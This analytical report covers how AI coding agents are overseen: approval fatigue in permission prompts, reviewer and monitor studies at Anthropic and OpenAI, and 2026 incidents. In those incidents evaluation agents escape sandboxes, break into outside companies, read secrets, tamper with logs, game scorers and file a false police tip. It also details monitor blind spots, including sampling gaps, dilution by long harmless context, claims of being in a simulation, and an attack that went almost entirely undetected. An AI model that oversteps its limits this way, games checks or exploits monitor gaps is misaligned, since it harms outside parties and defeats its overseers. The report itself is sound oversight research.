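An AI reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions can make an agent more or less safe, depending on what it replaces. For most users of Claude Code and Codex, it replaces either approving actions by hand many times a day or having no check at all. After enough harmless requests, people tend to approve new ones without reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

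### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic reported the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts in its August announcement, after reporting 93% in March 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. The August announcement also says that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything it proposes. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, which probably explains part of the gap between the two rejection rates.

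Many users avoid permission prompts, through the broad rules that auto mode ignores or in other ways. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits among Codex users inside OpenAI, including one user whose settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without restrictions.

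Users also approve individual steps less often as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so some may be supervising it differently.

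*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Because the analysis covers only reports of damage, it can't measure how often a person's refusal prevented harm.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be more careful when approving agent actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving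 agents and 43% among those who didn't, a difference that remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. The sample wasn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but people are probably more likely to understate this habit than to exaggerate it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared how people and auto mode handled the same dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

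The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

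The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so a person who approves commands out of habit adds very little as a second check. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

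The size of the gap is uncertain for several reasons. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. Anthropic commissioned the study to evaluate its own product, and the company didn't publish how many harmless commands either side refused. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but this is unlikely to explain auto mode's score because its false positive rate in earlier tests was 0.4%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a reviewer that judges them mainly by their text. When Ji and colleagues gave agents ambiguous requests, the reviewer missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it examined.

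Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers more often than people who approve actions out of habit. It didn't compare auto mode with someone who reads every command and cares about the result.

### Serious harm in real sessions

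Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would score 7 for severity.

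Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison uses real work, but auto mode was optional at the time, so users chose their own mode. People doing risky work on live systems may have preferred to approve each action themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. People who left agents running for hours may have preferred auto mode, which would make auto mode look worse because long sessions give an agent more chances to do harm. The net bias could favor either mode.

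The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety system didn't flag. If the system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual approval sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, Anthropic's rates would mean serious harm in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but more sessions with serious harm. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions in each group, so readers can't check for this or calculate a margin of error.

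The model that graded the sessions is another possible source of error. It had to judge whether the user had really asked for an action, which is the question auto mode's own reviewer most often gets wrong. If the grader also finds consent too readily, it would miss some of the harm that auto mode let through. The result supports the claim that auto mode is no worse than ordinary manual approval, but it doesn't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

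### What happens when people pay attention

People catch many more threats when they expect them. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about a third of the commands are threats. Across the 409,000 decisions analysed in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players caught about two thirds of the threats, roughly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

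Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, they blocked the deletion of a folder of build output 45% of the time. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. The threat they missed most often was a familiar-looking command that ran a script stored in the project. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server, but 65% of players approved the command.

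Better information can help people decide what to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Because the recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show the user that the file contains the raw invoices.

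The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests of this general kind, half of them malicious, using one of four interfaces.

| What the person sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
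| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but that difference could be chance. Even with the best interface, people who were looking for problems approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. At 33 seconds per request, reviewing the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions would take more than six and a half hours.

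Technical professionals were no better than other participants at noticing a manipulated agent in *Are You Sure?*, a study by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026). The 303 participants did tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that an attacker had manipulated. When they saw only a general warning at the start, they noticed something unusual in 8.6% of cases. A constant reminder raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25%. The participants were using an agent's answers, not approving its commands, so these rates don't transfer directly to permission prompts.

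Seeing an agent fail can make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, and usually felt confident when they had missed it. Immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, they fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that occasional visible failures won't keep people alert through a long session.

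In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Over months, relying on agents may also weaken the skills that people need to supervise them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skills, but don't test these measures.

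### Which decisions to leave to people

If attention is limited, asking people about more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each one, until they catch only one dangerous action in five. When this reviewer received all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when they received only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest. The simulation illustrates why people should review the decisions where their attention is most useful, but its results follow from the assumed fatigue and don't measure real people. Anthropic's testers missed most dangers even when fresh.

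One such decision is what the user meant, which the user already knows but an AI reviewer has to infer from the conversation. When an agent is about to clean up old branches, asking the user whether to include the team's shared ones would take a few seconds and could prevent their deletion. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had stepped in over a risky command.

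People can also judge a plan before the agent starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as replacing step-by-step prompts with a single decision. The coding agent Devin asks people to approve its plan and, later, the finished code changes. Developers seem to like this arrangement. In a small survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones.

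Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they review plans with some care, but they might still miss a dangerous one. An agent can also depart from its plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put effort into planning but rarely watched the agent work, and several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. Plan approval would therefore be safer with a monitor that compares the agent's actions with the plan.

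Rare, high-stakes actions are the other strong case for human review. Anthropic still advises users to carefully review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies compares careful experts with an AI reviewer on the same commands. Showing fewer prompts gives people more time for each one, but that probably isn't enough, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A high-stakes prompt should also look different from a routine one and show what the action would change. For the branch deletion, it could quote the user's request and list each branch, along with who created it and whether another copy exists.

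## Monitoring after the fact: records from AI companies

People can't read everything agents do, but they can read a few dozen transcripts a week if software picks the right ones. OpenAI and Anthropic run systems like this on agents their own staff use, and both have published results. These records cover far more activity than any experiment, but they contain much more about what the monitors found than about what they missed.

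### From millions of transcripts to a few dozen

The company first collects transcripts from the software that runs its agents. Simple filters or random sampling select which transcripts go to an AI monitor, and the monitor gives each one a score or severity level. A second stage removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, and people read the worst cases. They may then undo what the agent did, search for similar cases, or change the agent's instructions.

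A dangerous session can drop out at any of these steps, so

share caught = coverage × monitor's recall × share that survives the filters × share that reviewers recognise.

Suppose the system covers 90% of dangerous sessions, the monitor flags 95% of those, the second stage passes on 80% of the flagged ones, and reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous sessions they read. Reviewers then catch about 62% of all dangerous sessions, although the monitor's own detection rate is 95%.

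*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figures of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week and about 50 human reviews. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review at most about one transcript in a million.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI described its monitoring system in March 2026. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). It received each session's full history, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. It assigned suspicious sessions a category and severity level and alerted the teams that investigate them.

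Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

The alerts mostly concerned agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task. In one session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. Some of these attempts disguised what it was doing. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but didn't eliminate them. A live monitor could have blocked this agent's attempts, but reviewing the session afterwards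 led to a change that affected every later session.

OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had goals beyond their tasks, such as self-preservation. The strength of this finding depends on how often its monitoring misses bad behavior, which OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence in ordinary work. Its latest monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI cautioned that the test is easier than real use in several ways.

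Less than 0.1% of the traffic was not monitored, and most of that came from unusual or local setups. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that high coverage of one kind of activity can leave gaps elsewhere. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into another company's systems.

### Why staff reports are a weak test

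OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others they hadn't reported. This isn't good evidence of a low miss rate, because the reports aren't a random sample of all misbehaviour. Employees mostly report what they notice, and a monitor is likely to catch the same obvious cases.

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, 40 of them obvious and 60 subtle. Staff report 20, all obvious. A monitor that catches every obvious case and 10% of the subtle ones will flag all 20 reported sessions, find 26 more, and miss the other 54, all subtle. Comparing the monitor's flags with the staff reports shows that the monitor finds more than the staff do, but it doesn't show how many sessions both miss.

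Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would avoid this bias, but it works poorly when harm is very rare. Even if people read 3,000 of 20 million sessions and found nothing wrong, as many as 20,000 could be harmful. A company can better estimate its miss rate by planting dangerous transcripts and counting how many the system finds.

### What Anthropic's monitors cover

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes two monitors for the company's internal agents. One reads only an agent's latest output, including its reasoning. The other also reads the preceding history. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the company's August risk report, which gives similar sampling rates.

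| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Latest output | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Latest output | 5% |
| Tool calls that can change something, from common coding agents | Output and history | 25% |
| Other activity with signs of tool use | Output and history | 0.2% |
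| Everything else | Output and history | 0.02% |

The 25% rate can cover more than 25% of actions, because a monitor that reads an action with its history also reads the earlier actions. If the system samples each action independently and the monitor receives the full history, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading an action followed by nine more, but only a 25% chance of reading the last action in a session. The 0.2% rate provides much less protection, because a session of 50 actions has less than a 10% chance of being checked at all.

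Anthropic acknowledged in April that an agent could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. When it asked its models to guess the system's main weaknesses, they didn't name these. The company therefore treats the gaps more like a fixed reduction in the detection rate than like something an agent would exploit. That seems reasonable, but only as long as the gaps are kept secret from agents.

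The August report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored after the fact. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

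Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It said its earlier work had left out evaluations, the tests it runs on models. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Tests with synthetic transcripts

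Anthropic measures its monitors' detection rates by running them on synthetic transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. It produces some of these transcripts by instructing a model with few safety refusals to act as a misaligned agent. Others come from benchmarks such as SHADE-Arena, where an agent pursues a hidden side task alongside its official one. The company also uses attacks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system.

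The table shows selected results from April for the monitor that reads the history, first when it answered immediately and then after Anthropic let it reason before giving a verdict.

| Test | Immediate verdict | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Internal test set after 400,000 tokens of harmless work | 77% | 87% |
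| MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 68% | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| METR's medium-effort attack strategies that mostly failed | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Detection of METR's best attack strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

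Reasoning improved detection in most of these tests, but it also more than tripled the share of ordinary traffic that the monitor flagged. Long stretches of harmless work made the difficult cases much harder to find, which matches Martin and Roger's findings. The 32% result probably understates how well Anthropic's system performs, because its monitor runs many times during a session and often reads an action before much more work has followed it.

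METR's best strategy is a more serious problem. A monitor that catches 97% of one set of attacks may catch almost none of another, so an average over many tests can't predict how it would perform against an agent that knows its weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues add that METR found the monitoring missed delegated agents' calls entirely, along with traffic from outside Claude Code. Anthropic says it has fixed some of the weaknesses METR found, all of which it says were less severe than those it already knew about.

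The other monitor, which reads only the latest output, flagged 96% of the SHADE-Arena conversations but only 72% of a set of single synthetic outputs. In some of the outputs it missed, the agent had considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which an investigator might still want to know about.

Anthropic doesn't expect to need a perfect detection rate, because an agent that attempts sabotage once would probably attempt it again. Suppose an agent has many similar opportunities to attack and acts independently on each. Its chance of attacking exactly once is at most about 37%, and otherwise it would attack never or at least twice. If it attacked five times and each attack had an independent 50% chance of detection, the company would catch at least one 97% of the time.

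This is a good argument for monitoring after the fact when a company can undo the harm. It is weaker when the agent repeats the same kind of attack, because a monitor that misses the first attempt may miss the others for the same reason.

### What happens after a monitor raises a flag

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues that outsiders can't judge how well these systems work overall from what the companies publish. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for not reporting how many synthetic attacks pass the later filters and reach a person, although it reports how many its monitors flag. The paper also objects to OpenAI's comparison with staff reports, because employees may catch only obvious misbehaviour.

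Anthropic's April update includes one small test of the later filters. The company inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of real traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. With five cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Anthropic did not run this kind of test on its other monitor's second stage, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on detection.

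These filters discard 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads the history. In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. The monitoring flagged both incidents, but the system didn't pass either one to a person. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on its main risk scenarios, such as sabotage of safety research. A filter tuned to find scheming can therefore discard accidents, which users are more likely to encounter.

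GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real agent might carry out.

Anthropic's sampling rates partly meet the first recommendation, and its five-transcript test is a small step towards the second. The third is furthest from being met. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review the flags. They quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

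Human reviewers may not catch every problem that monitors flag. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training tasks, such as those a model can solve by cheating. The company wrote in its August post that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Reviewing an agent's transcript is different from reviewing a training task, but both depend on a person taking an alarm seriously when many alarms are false.

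Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to live X-ray scans. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate how much they catch in ordinary work. The test would still measure the whole process instead of one step.

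### How long detection takes

The delay that GovAI wants companies to report includes the time it takes someone to review the flag and then stop or repair the harm. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster monitoring would have made little difference there. A company could save more time by giving reviewers the authority and tools to stop an agent immediately.

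Anthropic's human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. This is fast enough to find a recurring problem and fix its cause, but too slow to limit damage from an agent that is still running.

A sudden increase in alarms could make the delay much longer. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, they would reach the last one almost two years later. A company would presumably assign more staff in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues are not sure this would be enough. They suggest that governments treat a growing delay as a warning sign.

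### Searching 481 million transcripts

A company can also search stored transcripts for problems that nobody was looking for at the time. Anthropic began doing this in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. But it missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

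The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included every transcript from its team that tests models for dangerous abilities, along with others from training, many other evaluations and agents working for other agents. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these, which would have taken one person more than 75 working years at one minute per transcript.

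The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about the specific problem Anthropic was looking for, but it is a weak test of how many unknown incidents the search would find. Finding all four is consistent with a true detection rate below 50%, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search.

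A search for internet access also can't rule out other kinds of harm in the transcripts. An agent that deletes files on an internal server may leave no web address in its transcript, so the first stage could discard the transcript before Claude reads it. Anthropic could run a separate search for deletions, but it would not cover unlogged sessions like the one on the computing cluster.

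## What monitors caught and missed in the 2026 incidents

The break-ins behind Anthropic's searches happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can break into computer systems. AI companies run these tests without some of the safeguards in their products, because those would block the hacking being tested. The companies rely on isolated environments to keep the agents away from real systems, but in 2026 agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached them.

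### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require finding and exploiting flaws in software. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but all of them could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used this server as a message board, and some found a way through it to the internet, where they looked for answers to their tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that around 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

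OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

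The agents continued for another week, until their activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported a flaw to its developer. When cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the message board was, although the staff who handled the June alert had found it. The repairs closed the routes that OpenAI knew about but didn't change what the agents were trying to do, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

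Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, when credentials its staff had recovered from the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. It disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

The discovery began with another security alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

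### What OpenAI's monitoring lacked

The alerts that led to these investigations came from tools that track networks, servers and accounts. None came from a monitor that read the agents' reasoning, because OpenAI had mostly used those monitors on its staff's coding agents rather than on research runs. Staff therefore learned that something had scanned the network, but had to work out which agents were responsible and why.

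Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have helped, because they described what they were doing quite openly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that worked together for days to trick the automated scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found that the models were explicit about such attempts in their reasoning. None of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

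OpenAI could also have predicted which runs needed the most attention. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A simple script could have selected long runs on unsolved tasks for closer monitoring, without judging the agents' actions.

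OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, Auto-review also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tried. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened and didn't publish how often either monitor flags harmless evaluation runs. Auto-review normally checks only requests for extra permissions, so in ordinary use it might not have checked all of these actions.

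An earlier alert would have prevented the break-in only if someone had acted on it. It is unclear from OpenAI's report whether the on-call staff in June lacked the authority to stop the run or chose not to stop it. OpenAI's new procedures address both possibilities. The most severe alerts now go at any hour to staff who can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

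Pausing by default makes sense for evaluations. By the earlier rule for blocking, even a small probability of harm justifies a pause, because a pause only delays the evaluation, while a break-in can harm another company. Pausing by default could also have limited the damage on 19 July, because a pause within an hour of the alert would have come well before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

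Stopping an agent can take longer than deciding to stop it. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt every run of a given evaluation or type of agent.

### Anthropic's four incidents

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified the first three incidents by the next day.

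In all four incidents, an agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the agent could attack.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
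- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it later broke into someone else's system.

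Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A live monitor would have had plenty of time, because each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 decided to publish the package at around action 70 but didn't succeed until around action 1,400. Even a person who checked every few hours would probably have had a chance to stop it. In the Opus 4.6 run, the agent tried to give up another seven times, so a script that counted failed attempts to quit could have alerted someone.

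The quickest response came from outside Anthropic, when the registry's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour. But outside organisations didn't reliably notice the agents. When Anthropic published its first account, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

### Replaying Anthropic's monitors on the incidents

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its newer monitors for sandbox escapes, which block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic had designed these monitors after learning about the incidents, and it gave no detection rate or false positive rate. They do have a simpler job than a general monitor, though. Almost every action in a hacking exercise looks dangerous, but an agent that unexpectedly reaches the internet has clearly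 gone somewhere it shouldn't.

Anthropic also tried the classifiers that prevent customers from using Claude for hacking. They would have blocked all three runs, raising an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns, including many before the agent reached the internet. The classifiers are therefore useless for these evaluations, because they would have stopped the permitted exercise as well as the real attack.

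The table shows the results for auto mode's reviewer and for an after-the-fact monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions flagged by the after-the-fact monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Incident flagged, rate not published |
| The same monitor without the agent's reasoning | About 50% | Not published | None |

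Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, but Anthropic didn't test this enough to estimate how often it would eventually get through. Auto mode did badly on the research model, possibly because auto mode is instructed to allow hacking exercises and this run looked much like an ordinary exercise.

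The after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. No such monitor was running at the time, but in a later replay, the monitor accepted the agent's repeated claims that it was in a simulation and treated the agent's actions as harmless. A 1% flag rate would hardly stand out, because in April a version of Anthropic's monitor flagged the same share of ordinary internal traffic.

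The transcript contained good evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the agent clearly recognised this evidence after only about 1% of its actions. A monitor that read only the results, and not the agent's reasoning, would have seen the same evidence without the agent's interpretation of it.

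The agent's statements also influenced people. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company said it should have avoided making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

Removing the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because the monitor caught the research model only after the model had written that it was causing harm. When the monitor ran without the model's reasoning, it flagged nothing. Judging by these results, the earlier idea of running one check with the reasoning and one without, and responding if either raises a flag, would have caught all three incidents. OpenAI's agents were open about cheating, so their reasoning could be very useful to a monitor, but Mythos 5's reasoning made a real attack look like an exercise.

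The tests also suggest that a monitor's warning is more likely to work if it comes just before the risky action. Anthropic resumed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A monitor therefore still needs a way to block the action if the agent continues after a warning.

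### The false homicide tip

In another incident, in July 2026, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The agent wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted the form.

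*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agent sent the tip on 18 July, that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and that the police learned of it on 7 October. The police said the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, but they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic discovered the tip almost three weeks after publishing the results of its search of 481 million transcripts, which had found no other incidents as severe as the break-ins.

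Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, giving personal data and any destructive submission, but not form submissions in general. A monitor that checked the agent's actions against this list might have found nothing wrong, unless it considered a false police tip destructive. A rule against submitting any form would have prevented the tip, but also blocked harmless tasks such as using a search box. An allowlist of websites where the agent may submit forms would be safer.

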